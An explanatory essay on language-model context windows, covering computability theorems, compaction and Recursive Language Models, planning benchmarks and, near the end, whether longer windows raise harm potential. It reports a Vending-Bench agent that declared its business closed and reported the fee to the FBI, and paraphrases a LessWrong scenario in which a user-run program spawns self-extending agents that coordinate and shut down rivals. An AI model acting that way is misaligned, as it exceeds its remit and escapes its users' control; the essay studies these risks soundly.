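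The right estimate is 68 percent after one head and 80 percent after ten heads in a row, but the model gives 67 and 92. Adding two heads and two tails to the prompt lowers the second estimate to 81, but also lowers the first to 57. Adding eight heads and four tails instead brings both close to the right values, at 67 and 79, but the model then gives 60 percent after a single tail, when the right estimate is 32. No list of invented tosses gives the right estimate in every case, because the model's formula cannot represent the fact that the coin is one of two. In the paper's experiments, soft prompts improved the predictions but didn't remove this limit, whereas training can change the formula. *Skill Neologisms* (2026) informally states the general condition that the new task must be similar enough to the training tasks for the weights to already contain the necessary circuits.

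*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves further limits on prompts made of ordinary text. No fixed transformer can solve every possible task, even with a different prompt for each, if the prompts must be of manageable length. This is plausible because the 32,000 bits in a full GPT-3 prompt can't settle more than 32,000 unrelated yes-or-no answers. If a transformer fails at a task with long answers, a very short prompt usually won't help, because it has little effect on the later part of the output. A prompt far longer than the task tends to make the transformer give the same answer to every question that has the same length and ends in the same token. A prompt whose length is proportional to that of the answers avoids both problems.

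These results on length hold "with high probability", so there can be exceptions, and a trained model may well be one. Current models do answer short questions about very long documents, so a long document doesn't have to keep a short question from affecting the output. The advice on testing is easier to apply. Yu and colleagues show that someone tuning a prompt on sample questions needs at least roughly as many samples as the prompt has tokens, or the prompt may work only on those samples. Finding the best prompt is also computationally hard. Even for a single question and answer, deciding whether a good enough prompt exists is NP-complete, so no known method stays practical in the worst cases as the problem grows.

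### Unlimited steps in a limited window

Merrill and Sabharwal assume that everything the model has written stays in the window, so a calculation with a million written steps would need a window of more than a million tokens. Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, showed that the model can drop old steps, so the window has to hold only what the calculation still needs.

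They compare transformers with the Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. It has a tape divided into cells and a head that reads one cell at a time. A fixed table of rules tells it, for each internal state and each symbol it reads, which symbol to write, which state to enter and whether to move left or right. SPACE[s(n)] is the set of yes-or-no problems that such a machine can solve for inputs of length n with about s(n) cells of tape, however many steps it takes. WINDOW[s(n)] is the set that a transformer can solve with a window of about s(n) tokens, however many tokens it writes. ("About" means up to a constant factor.) The transformer's size, meaning the number of its weights times the bits in each, must stay the same for all inputs. Provided the window is at least as long as the input, the theorem is

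WINDOW[s(n)] = SPACE[s(n)]

Li and Wang prove this by showing that each machine can simulate the other. The easier direction is simulating the transformer on a Turing machine. The Turing machine keeps the latest s(n) tokens on its tape, calculates the next token in extra workspace, appends it, deletes the oldest token and clears the workspace. The workspace also needs only about s(n) cells, so the total stays within the limit.

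The argument for the opposite direction uses a Post machine, which has a queue instead of a tape. The machine can read only the front of the queue and write only at the back. It can still imitate a Turing machine by moving the tape's contents around the queue until the right cell reaches the front. A context window behaves like a queue when the oldest token drops out each time the model writes a new one.

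The transformer that does this has one layer and one attention head. Each token stands for a symbol paired with the machine's state. The position signal gives the oldest token in the window a score of 2, the newest 1 and all others 0. Attention in this construction goes entirely to the token with the highest score, so it fetches the oldest symbol. The current state is already in the newest token. The rest of the layer works as a lookup table of the machine's rules and produces the next pair. For a longer window, only the position signal has to change.

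A counter shows how much a short window can do. Suppose the window holds a binary number with the last digit first, so 7, which is 0111, appears as 1, 1, 1, 0. To add one, the model starts with a carry of 1 and deals with one digit per token:

| Oldest digit | Carry before | New digit written | Carry after |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

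After four tokens the old digits have left the window, which now holds 0, 0, 0, 1 (8 in decimal). Each token must also record the carry and whether its digit is the last of the number, so the model needs a vocabulary of eight tokens. With 40 digits, the counter goes through 2⁴⁰ states, about 1.1 trillion, in a window of 40 tokens. A short window therefore limits working memory, but it doesn't limit the number of steps in the same way.

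Time is the practical obstacle. Each count takes 40 tokens, so the full run takes about 44 trillion tokens, or about 14,000 years at 100 tokens per second. A single wrong digit would make every later count wrong, and a model that makes one error per million tokens would get through about 25,000 counts before its first error. In general, simulating t steps of a Turing machine that uses s cells can take about t × s tokens.

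Many problems need far less memory than time. In the warehouse puzzle Sokoban, a program can search for a solution while storing little more than the current position, although theorists expect the search to take exponentially long on large puzzles. The solution to a Tower of Hanoi puzzle is much longer than a description of its board. Ryan Williams proved in 2025 that any calculation of t steps can run in roughly √(t log t) memory. For a trillion steps, that is about six million cells, ignoring constant factors, but running the calculation this way takes much longer.

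Li and Wang set the weights by hand. Their theorem establishes that suitable weights exist, but not that training on text would produce them. Some evidence suggests that models can learn to work this way on a small scale. In 2025, Chenxiao Yang and colleagues trained a transformer with 25 million weights and a window of 2,048 tokens to erase intermediate steps it no longer needed. It solved 97 percent of a set of logic puzzles known as Einstein's puzzles.

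### One model with one window

Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, accept such theorems but object to the conclusions people draw from them. A computing system is Turing-complete if it can compute anything a Turing machine can, for inputs of any length. In Li and Wang's construction, a longer input requires a longer window, so each input length needs a different version of the transformer. But a company releases one model with one window, and when the text outgrows that window, something else has to select what the model reads next.

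Cui and colleagues therefore describe a system with three parts, (T, D, C). T is the transformer, which has fixed weights, fixed precision and a window of N tokens. It turns the contents of the window into probabilities for the next token. D is the rule that picks a token from these probabilities. C is the context manager, which stores the text so far, chooses what goes into the window at each step, and updates the stored text after each new token. The behavior of T and D does not change between their examples, so any difference in power comes from C.

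A manager that summarises lets the window fill up and then has the model replace the contents with something shorter. Apart from input it hasn't read yet, the system has only the window, and its memory is constant because N tokens can take only a finite number of values. Such a system can't check whether two strings of arbitrary length are the same. Suppose a toy window holds ten binary digits. It has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible contents, but there are 2,048 strings of eleven digits, so at least two of those strings must leave the window with the same contents. From then on, the system treats them alike. If it accepts the first string followed by a copy of itself, it will also wrongly accept the second followed by a copy of the first. For the same reason, it can't recognise palindromes or check additions of arbitrary length.

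A manager that appends keeps the whole text in a queue outside the window. At each step, it shows the model the first N tokens, adds the model's new token to the end of the queue and removes the first token. The model can rewrite every token before it is removed, so the system has as much memory as the input is long. Cui and colleagues show that this system is exactly as powerful as a Turing machine with that much tape, even with a window of only two tokens. If the model may write two tokens for each one removed, the queue can grow without limit and the system becomes Turing-complete, as Dale Schuurmans and colleagues showed in 2024. A chat program that drops old messages, by contrast, shows the model the latest text and never brings back what it drops.

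If the manager C can run programs in a language such as Python, the system is Turing-complete whatever model T is, even an untrained one, because C can do any calculation by itself.

| Context manager | Text kept outside the window | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Summarises | None, apart from unread input | Constant |
| Appends to a queue | As much as the input | Grows in proportion to the input |
| Reads and writes a store, or runs programs | Unlimited | Unlimited |

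This disagreement is partly about the word "universal". Few people object to calling a laptop a universal computer, even though its memory is fixed, because its owner can add a disk. The distinction still matters in practice, since giving an agent a file system is much easier than extending a trained model's context window. The constant-memory result is less alarming for real systems than it may seem, because a million tokens can take so many different values that a real agent will fail for other reasons long before it runs out of them. The theory also leaves out skill, and Cui and colleagues call for work on what models can learn to do within given resources.

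### Summaries, notes and helpers

Developers had to manage context from the start because GPT-3's window was so small. Andrew Mayne built one of the first applications, AI Channels, in 2020. In *Context as an AI Lever*, he recalls that it let conversations go on "forever" by summarizing them and then summarizing the summaries. If a program condenses every 1,500 tokens of conversation to 150, ten summaries take up 1,500 tokens. Condensing those ten to 150 tokens leaves a summary of 15,000 tokens of conversation.

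Compaction in current agents works on the same principle, with much more room. Cui and colleagues mention that three coding tools, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, have commands for it, called /compact or /compress. Anthropic explained in 2025 that Claude Code has the model keep design decisions, unsolved bugs and implementation details in the summary and leave out repetitive tool output. Claude Code also puts the agent's five most recently used files back into the context, so the agent doesn't depend on a summary of the code it is editing.

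An agent can also keep notes during a job, in the same kind of file that carries memory between sessions. A coding agent might keep a list of tasks and tick off the finished ones. The notes keep their exact wording when the context is compacted, so the agent can reread them afterwards. Claude kept notes like these when Anthropic had it play Pokémon. Over thousands of moves, it tracked counts, such as how many levels a creature had gained towards a target, and maps of places it had explored. Storage that a model can read and write gives it unlimited memory in theory, but the model can use only what it records and later looks up.

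Helper models spread the reading over several windows. A main agent gives each helper a question and some material, and the helper returns a short report. Suppose ten helpers each read 150,000 tokens and return a 1,500-token report. The main agent then draws on 1.5 million tokens of material while using 15,000 tokens of its own window. This works well when the parts are independent, for example when each helper looks into a different company. It works less well when the answer depends on connecting details from different helpers' material, since a helper that sees only one of the details may leave it out of its report. Using helpers also takes more tokens overall. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its multi-agent research system used about fifteen times as many tokens as an ordinary chat.

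### Recursive Language Models

Alex Zhang, Tim Kraska and Omar Khattab combined outside storage, programs and helpers in a design they call Recursive Language Models (RLMs). They published it in December 2025 and last revised it in May 2026, according to a post about the method, *long context needs recursion not bigger windows*. Their main idea is to keep the long prompt out of the model's window altogether and let the model examine it with code.

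Suppose the prompt contains 5,000 customer messages, and the question is how many of them complain about late delivery. An RLM might handle it like this:

1. The harness loads the messages into a variable in a Python session. The main model receives only the question, the size of the text and instructions for using the session.
2. The model writes a line of code that prints the first few messages, so that it can see the format. The session returns the output, shortened if it is too long.
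3. The model writes a loop that divides the messages into 50 batches of 100 and sends each batch to a helper model, which labels every message as a complaint about lateness or something else.
4. The session stores the labels in another variable, and a further line of code counts them.
5. The model gives the total as its answer. If the answer is very long, the model can instead name the variable that contains it, so the output limit doesn't apply.

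At recursion depth 1 the helpers are ordinary models. At depth 2, they have Python sessions and helpers of their own.

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab tested the method on four main tasks. In one, the model answers questions about large codebases. In BrowseComp-Plus, it has to combine facts from several of 1,000 documents, which total 6 to 11 million tokens. In OOLONG, it has to classify almost every line of a text by its meaning and then count or compare the results. In OOLONG-Pairs, it has to find all pairs of users that meet some condition. There are 4,950 pairs to consider for 100 users, and the work grows with the square of the text's length.

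The table shows the scores, out of 100, for GPT-5.

| Task | Prompt sent directly | Compaction | RLM, depth 1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Code questions | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 0.0 | 70.5 | 91.3 |
| OOLONG | 44.0 | 46.0 | 56.5 |
| OOLONG-Pairs | 0.1 or less | 0.0 | 58.0 |

GPT-5 scored low when the BrowseComp-Plus prompts and some of the code prompts were sent to it directly, because they were too long for its window. The OOLONG prompts did fit, but GPT-5 still found almost none of the pairs in OOLONG-Pairs when it read the text directly. It found more than half of them when it used code and helpers. The RLM has no clear benefit on short texts and was consistently ahead only above about 16,000 tokens.

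Much of the gain comes from keeping the text outside the window. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.1, scored 0 on BrowseComp-Plus when the documents were in its prompt and 84 when they were stored outside it. Its score rose from 12 to 62 on code questions, but only from 0.1 to 6.5 on OOLONG-Pairs. Helpers seem to matter most when the system has to judge the meaning of every line, since code without them can only search for keywords.

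The RLM cost an average of 99 cents per question on BrowseComp-Plus. The cheaper GPT-5 mini would have cost between $1.50 and $2.75 to read the same material once, if it had been able to. Across the tests, the median RLM run was cheaper than the median run of the plain model, but the average was higher because some runs went wrong and kept calling helpers. The runs could also be slow because the test version waited for each helper to finish before calling the next.

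More recursion doesn't reliably help. With the open-weight model Qwen3-Coder, going from depth 1 to depth 3 raised the score on BrowseComp-Plus from 44.7 to 68.7 but lowered it on OOLONG from 48 to 32. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab attribute the losses to faulty code, which Qwen3-Coder wrote much more often than GPT-5 and which spoiled the work of helpers further down. Qwen3-Coder also made thousands of helper calls on simple tasks until the researchers added a warning to its instructions. Other models ran out of output tokens while reasoning, and some returned their plan as the final answer.

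The method can also lower scores. On a set of problems that need long chains of reasoning, it raised GPT-5.2's overall score from 38.7 to 50.6 and its chess score from 36.6 to 93, but its mathematics score fell from 26 to 5.6 and its computer science score from 40.4 to 11. With hints on how to divide the problems, GPT-5.2 scored higher than the plain model in all five subjects and reached 65.6 overall. The model evidently had the skills but often failed to split the work properly without hints.

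These results fit the theory well. A harness that runs Python is Turing-complete with any model, but the small Qwen3-8B did poorly in it because it wasn't good enough at programming. Training Qwen3-8B on about a thousand successful runs by Qwen3-Coder improved its results by an average of 28.3 percent. In another experiment, a model with 4 billion weights learned to use the harness on MRCR texts of up to 64,000 tokens with two needles, and the skill carried over to texts of up to a million tokens with eight needles. The method's designers reported all these figures. GPT-5 is now several generations old, and newer models may do better with a long prompt in the window and probably also write better code for searching one outside it.

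### What summaries lose

An agent has to write a summary before anyone knows the next question. If it condenses a month of bank transactions to "spending was normal, mostly food and rent", it can no longer tell whether the same shop charged the customer twice, because the summary, though accurate, leaves out the individual charges. A similar difficulty arises in BrowseComp-Plus, where a fact in one document may look unimportant until the model reads another. Compaction still scored 70.5 there, so a good summary often keeps what matters. On OOLONG-Pairs, where almost any line can affect the answer, compaction scored close to zero.

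A summary's length limits how much information it can carry. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 2,000-token summary can hold at most about 4 kilobytes, whether it replaces 20,000 tokens or a million. Exact figures, file names and the wording of instructions take up a lot of that space. Summaries also often omit reasons. If a coding agent's summary records that the agent chose one library, but not that it had tried another and found a fault, the agent may well try the faulty one again.

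Losses compound when a model summarizes repeatedly. If each round has a 90 percent chance of keeping any given detail, a detail from the beginning has a 35 percent chance (0.9¹⁰) of surviving ten rounds and a 12 percent chance of surviving twenty. A false statement in one summary becomes part of the source for the next, and the model has no original to compare it with. A larger window reduces the number of rounds. A job that produces two million tokens needs about ten rounds if the harness summarizes every 200,000 tokens, but only two if it summarizes every million.

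A harness can avoid permanently losing information by saving the full history in a file and putting only the summary in the context. The agent can then search the file when it needs a detail, provided something in the summary prompts it to look. A note such as "The user set conditions for deleting files, see message 1" takes about a dozen tokens and is safer than a paraphrase of the conditions.

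## Whether a longer window makes a model better at planning

A longer window lets a model read more about a problem and write more reasoning before it answers, and both could improve its plans. But in the experiments most relevant to this question, models usually failed because they got a simple step wrong or lost track of their progress, and extra text in the context sometimes made these errors more likely.

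### Finding a plan, carrying it out and keeping track

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) defines planning as deciding which steps to take and in what order, and execution as carrying them out. A long task also requires tracking, which means knowing which steps are finished and the situation they have produced.

The Tower of Hanoi puzzle shows the difference. It has three pegs and a stack of disks on the first, with the largest at the bottom. The solver must move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 20 disks take at least 1,048,575.

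A complete plan for the Tower of Hanoi fits into a few lines. With an even number of disks, every odd-numbered move takes the smallest disk to the next peg, or from the third peg back to the first. Every even-numbered move is the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk in place. With two disks, the small one moves to the second peg, the large one moves to the third, and then the small one moves to the third.

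The solver also has very little to remember. The state of the puzzle is the peg that each of the 20 disks is on. There are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible states, so 32 bits are enough to record one. The full list of moves, at about ten tokens per move, would take more than ten million tokens, ten times the window of a leading model. A solver that needs its whole history in its context window therefore can't finish, but one that needs only the rule, the current position and the last move could manage with a few hundred tokens.

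| Ability | In Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks | What a longer window could add |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a plan | Working out the rule | More facts about the problem and more room for reasoning |
| Carrying out the steps | Applying the rule 1,048,575 times | Room for a longer answer, with the instructions still in view |
| Keeping track | Knowing which peg each disk is on | A full record, so the model depends less on notes and summaries |

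### The dispute over Tower of Hanoi

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), which many readers took as proof that language models can't really plan. The researchers gave models Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles, and a simulator checked every move. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 could use up to 64,000 tokens per attempt, and each model made 25 attempts at each size of puzzle. On Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models did well with a few disks, but their accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight and soon reached zero. Near that point they also wrote less reasoning than they had on easier puzzles, although they had plenty of tokens left.

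In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) replied that the test had confused the ability to plan with the ability to write out a long answer. At ten tokens per move, the solution for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens and the one for 13 takes about 82,000, more than the models could write. Some models stopped early and wrote that they were doing so to keep the answer short. When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, while listing the moves would have taken about 330,000.

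The program shows that the models had a plan, though perhaps only because the solution is in many textbooks. It doesn't show that they could carry out the plan move by move. Lawsen ran only a few trials and concedes that most models failed well before they reached the output limit. For eight disks, the list of moves takes about 2,550 tokens, or 4 percent of the 64,000-token output limit.

Shojaee and colleagues made the same point in a revised version, from which they dropped all puzzles with more than 12 disks. The first wrong move typically came at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks, and within the first 100 of 1,023 with ten. The models still failed at about the same puzzle size when the prompt included the solution method. This suggests that they had trouble with execution or tracking, since they no longer needed to find a method. Randomness in word choice wasn't the main cause either,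 since DeepSeek-R1 failed at eight disks with it switched off and solved 18 percent of those puzzles with it on.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) got around the output limit by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, with each new prompt starting from the position reached so far. The model still began to struggle at about eight disks. Two copies of the model, taking turns with a shared memory of the moves, began to struggle at four disks and often moved disks back and forth endlessly. The shared history may have contributed to this, but so may the division of the work between two copies.

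Output limits therefore explain the failures at 13 disks or more, where a larger allowance would have helped, but not the collapse at eight disks.

River Crossing, another of the Apple puzzles, is a better test of finding a plan. Several actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless his own agent is there too. Lawsen pointed out that Apple had included cases with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only solvable cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably got 100 pairs across with a boat for four, which takes up to 200 moves, but had the most difficulty with five pairs and a boat for three. That version fits into a few hundred tokens. It seems to be hard because very few sequences of crossings work, and a longer window doesn't change that.

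### A million moves with short contexts

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) solved the 20-disk puzzle with GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't produce separate reasoning tokens. They made a new request for every move. Each prompt contained the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model had to give the next move and the resulting position. The software included that move and position in the next prompt and left out the earlier history.

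Short contexts alone would not have been enough. A model that gets one move in a thousand wrong has practically no chance of making a million correct moves in a row. Meyerson and colleagues therefore had the model answer each request several times, until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If an answer is right with probability p, and all wrong answers agree with each other (the worst case), the right one wins a race to a lead of k votes with probability

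1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

If each vote is correct with probability p = 0.999 and a move needs a lead of k = 3 votes to win, voting picks a wrong move about once in a billion times, so the whole run succeeds 99.9 percent of the time. With p = 0.99, the run succeeds only 34 percent of the time, but raising k to 4 increases this to 99 percent.

These figures assume that errors are independent. In practice, long or badly formatted answers were often wrong, and tended to be wrong on the same moves. The software threw out any answer over 750 tokens or in the wrong format. Even so, one move took 18 rounds of voting.

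Voting also depends on dividing the task into small steps. If each request covered 1,000 moves and the model got 99 percent of single moves right, only about one answer in 23,000 would be entirely correct. The software would have to request a huge number of answers before two correct ones matched.

The result shows that a very long task doesn't need a long window if the rule is known and the state is small. It isn't evidence that short contexts make models better planners, because Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and the division into steps, which are often the hard part of a real project. They also didn't run the same voting with the full history in the prompt, so the experiment doesn't isolate the short context's contribution. Encouragingly, the error rate per move hardly changed as they added disks.

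A model that works in isolated steps is given only the current position, so it can't detect that an earlier move was a mistake. *LEAD* (2026), which tests isolated steps on Tower of Hanoi and a checkers puzzle, calls this problem the "no-recovery bottleneck" in its title.

### Errors that breed errors

Sinha and colleagues removed planning from the task. They gave models a dictionary that maps common five-letter words to numbers between −99 and 99. Each turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But Qwen3-32B, which did best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models tested, had less than an even chance of completing 15 turns without an error.

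Errors add up quickly even at a constant rate. If each step succeeds with probability p, the number of steps a model completes with a success rate of one half is

ln 0.5 / ln p

This gives 69 steps for p = 0.99 and 693 for p = 0.999. Raising the success rate of each step by 0.9 percentage points therefore makes the feasible task ten times as long.

However, the rate got worse as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with made-up ones and varied the share of errors among them. With an error-free history, smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced their accuracy. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 stayed almost perfect. All of these models became less accurate as the share of errors in the history rose. A model trained to continue text plausibly may treat a string of wrong sums as a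 pattern to continue.

In one experiment, Sinha and colleagues changed little besides how many recent turns Gemma 3 12B could see. The fewer it saw, the longer it could keep up a running total. This worked because the latest total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns. If the task had been to recall the word from turn 3, removing that turn would have made it impossible.

Qwen3 models that reason before answering didn't have this problem, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Most leading models now reason this way, so they may be less prone to it than the models of 2025. But Sinha and colleagues also reviewed failed agent runs on more realistic tests and judged that 20 to 48 percent of them, depending on the test, followed a similar pattern. In one online shopping task, an agent kept rewording its search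 and paging through irrelevant results.

One test measured how many additions a reasoning model could do in a single turn with at least 80 percent accuracy. GPT-5 completed 2,176 with a window of 400,000 tokens, while Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 120 with a window of more than a million.

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, measured tracking separately from the other parts of a task. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched off, had to process 400 records one after another. For each record it wrote a running count, copied a code and added two numbers. If it had seen the code before, it had to report a duplicate instead. Over 20 runs, or 8,000 steps, it never got the count wrong. It handled duplicates less reliably, and errors rose from about 0.2 percent per step in the first half to 1.1 percent in the second, partly because some of the repeated codes now lay 150 or 300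 steps back.

Serval then put a block of irrelevant text in front of each new record, and the count went wrong in all 20 runs. The additions were no less accurate, as far as the data can show. The window was never close to full. At step 100 the extra text lengthened the prompt from about 5,900 tokens to 6,700, and the model could take almost 41,000. Adding useful text, a list of the codes seen so far, made the model somewhat better at spotting duplicates, but the count still went wrong in every run.

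Once the count was wrong, it usually stayed wrong. In another experiment, Serval changed one of the model's own counts from 101 to 111, and the model continued with 112, 113 and so on in all 20 runs. When a line before each record gave the last correct count, the model returned to the right number within two steps. With the irrelevant text included, the count went wrong in 15 of 20 runs without such reminders and in none with them.

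The reminders came from a program that had the correct answer. A harness can likewise supply the number of finished files, but not something like whether a customer is satisfied. Serval tested only a small model in detail, and a leading model could probably handle far more irrelevant text. Still, the experiment shows that text can disrupt tracking even when it fits in the window.

### Agents over long runs

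Google's report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a similar problem in an agent that played the video game Pokémon Blue. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepts a million tokens, but once the context had grown well beyond 100,000, the agent tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans. Google calls this anecdotal. No one ran the same part of the game with a shorter history for comparison, and the later parts of the game may be harder. Google also credits the agent's success partly to the model's ability to reason over 100,000 tokens, so the context seems to have helped up to a point.

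According to the extract from Google's report in *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026), the harness replaced the recorded actions with a summary every 100 turns and compressed the summaries again every 1,000 to keep the history manageable. Every 25 turns, a second copy of Gemini checked the same context for mistakes. The harness also kept a map of the explored areas in the context, which gave the model a current state to work from.

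*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests how well models run a simulated vending machine business. The model starts with $500, pays $2 a day, and has to find suppliers, order goods by email, stock the machine and set prices. Each task is simple, but a run takes up to 2,000 messages and typically uses about 25 million tokens. The model saw only the latest 30,000 tokens but could save notes elsewhere. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average of $2,218, compared with $844 for the one human who tried, but in its worst run it sold nothing.

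Many of the breakdowns began when an agent received an email with an expected delivery date, assumed on the morning of that day that the goods had arrived, and got an error trying to stock them. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead declared the business closed, discovered that it was still paying the daily fee, and reported this to the FBI as a cybercrime.

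If the agents failed because they had lost old information, their sales should have stopped soon after the 30,000-token context filled up and the harness began to drop text. The table gives the average day of each event.

| Model | Context full | Sales stopped |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51 | 102 |
| o3-mini | 52 | 86 |
| GPT-4o mini | 57 | 71 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 65 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47 | 50 |
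| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33 | 35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 111 | 25 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9 | 15 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 32 | 8 |

Backlund and Petersson found a correlation of only 0.167 between the day a model's context filled and the day it stopped selling, and concluded that long input can't be the sole explanation. Excluding Gemini 2.0 Pro raises the correlation to 0.81. Even the higher figure wouldn't prove much, because a model that uses few tokens per simulated day will reach both events later. The results for individual models are better evidence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its context was full, while Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped 24 days before its context filled. For three of the Gemini models, the two events came within a week of each other, so lost information may have played a part there.

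Backlund and Petersson also ran GPT-4o mini with context limits of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens and changed nothing else. The agents with more context did worse. This experiment tests the question directly, but it used one small model with five runs per setting, and results varied widely between runs. It also didn't test limits above 60,000 tokens, so it can't show how an agent would do with a million.

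Andon Labs has since built a harder version. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, each run lasts a simulated year and includes dishonest suppliers and late deliveries. Andon Labs reported average final balances of about $4,970 for Claude Opus 4.5 and $8,020 for Opus 4.6, so the later model ran the business better. The blog post *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* reports that the harness limits every model to 69,000 tokens of context. If that is right, the larger window of Opus 4.6 can't have caused the improvement.

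It is harder to say whether the breakdowns have stopped, because an average over five runs can hide one that collapsed. *AutoVend* (2026) argues more generally that final results do little to explain why an agent succeeds or fails. The founders of Andon Labs evidently still see a problem. In a 2026 interview with the podcast Latent Space, they discussed why long context windows can drive agents into "meltdown loops". That claim goes further than their 2025 paper but fits their test with the three limits.

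### Window size and time horizon

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's 50 percent time horizon, which is the length of task, in working time for a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a horizon of 60 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 320 minutes, although both have a window of 200,000 tokens. METR made a correction in March that lowered the figures for recent models by up to a fifth, but even with a full fifth taken off, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon would be 256 minutes, more than four times that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

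Greater reliability could account for such a gain. As a rough illustration, if each minute of human work counts as one step, the formula from Sinha and colleagues gives an error rate of 1.15 percent per step for a 60-minute horizon and 0.22 percent for a 320-minute horizon. Opus 4.5 could therefore have reached its horizon by making about a fifth as many mistakes per step, without a larger context window.

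So the window can't be the only thing that determines how long a task a model can complete. The comparison doesn't show that window size is irrelevant, because it includes no model with a smaller or larger window. With 8,000-token windows, both models might have failed at most of the longer tasks. Opus 4.5 may make better use of its 200,000 tokens, in which case context still mattered but the published window size doesn't reflect the improvement. The harness controls how much of the window an agent uses, so a difference in harness or token budget between the two measurements could also explain part of the gap.

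The tasks may not need much context. Epoch AI estimates that a person reads and thinks roughly 100,000 tokens in a working day, so 320 minutes of work would fit into a 200,000-token window, though an agent that reads whole files and makes several failed attempts can use far more. Some tasks that take a human hours also need little context because each step depends only on the latest result, as in Tower of Hanoi. As time horizons grow to several days, the window may become a tighter limit, at least on work that can't be summarised easily.

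### Tasks that need a lot of material in view

Changes to a large codebase are the best argument for a longer window, which can improve the plan when it depends on connections the model has to notice first. Suppose an online shop stores prices in dollars and wants to change to cents. A search for the function that returns a price finds the 40 places that call it, but misses a report that reads prices straight from the database and a discount rule that treats any number above 500 as a mistake. If the relevant files contain 300,000 tokens, a model with a window of 200,000 has to choose what to read before it knows what matters. A model with a window of a million can read all the files before deciding in what order to make the changes.

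The Tower of Hanoi experiments provide no evidence about such cases, because a list of twenty positions describes the puzzle completely but would be too short to describe the shop's software. A summary of each file could easily leave out the number 500.

Sinha and colleagues also told Gemma 3 models to check their previous total before each new addition. This made the models more accurate in the early turns, but the checks used so many tokens that the models ran out of context sooner and then did much worse. With a larger window, the checks might have helped for longer.

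The evidence from code is mixed. In 2025 Stefano Rando and colleagues built LongCodeBench, which includes real bugs to fix and varies how much code the model receives. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate fell from 29 percent to 3 percent as the input grew, though that model is now several generations old. GPT-5 answered far more questions about large codebases correctly when it searched the code with programs instead of holding it all in its context window.

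A direct test would give one current model the same repairs with its context limited to 50,000, 200,000 and a million tokens, in the same harness and with the same total budget. Half of the repairs should depend on a single file and half on details scattered across many files. If a longer window improves planning, scores on the multi-file repairs should rise with the limit, while scores on the single-file repairs should stay about the same.

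## Whether a longer window makes a model more able to cause harm

A short window limits how much a model can work with at once, and some people have treated this limit as a safeguard. An agent can get around it by storing text elsewhere and running for longer. In tests of hacking skill, success has risen with the total number of tokens an agent is allowed to use, even when its window stayed the same. A long context can also make a model refuse harmful requests either more or less often.

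### The argument from a short window

An ambitious harmful plan takes many steps, and whoever carries it out has to remember which ones are finished. A text predictor keeps nothing from one request to the next, so it seems unable to carry out such a plan, even if its training has made it inclined to.

Veedrac's *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022), an essay on the forum LessWrong, sets out this argument to dispute it. The essay imagines a much-improved GPT with better intuition than any human. One pass through its network is equivalent to perhaps ten seconds of human thought. The model has no memory or goals of its own, and every request starts from the same weights, so nothing it works out accumulates. It also has no information about the date or who is using it.

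A user asks this model how to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and it recommends buying them online. The user asks for a better way, and it answers with a program of a few lines. If the user ran the program, the essay suggests, events could go like this:

1. The program asks a language model for a list of ideas for getting paperclips.
2. For each idea, it sends a separate request for code that carries the idea out, and runs the code.
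3. One of these requests leads to the suggestion that the separate attempts should share information, such as how much time is left. The code for this suggestion rebuilds the original program with that feature added.
4. The rebuilt program starts more programs, which send requests of their own. Many of them fail or duplicate each other.
5. One program starts to record the others' results in a database. Its later requests include summaries of these records, so it works in a more coordinated way than the rest, and it shuts them down.

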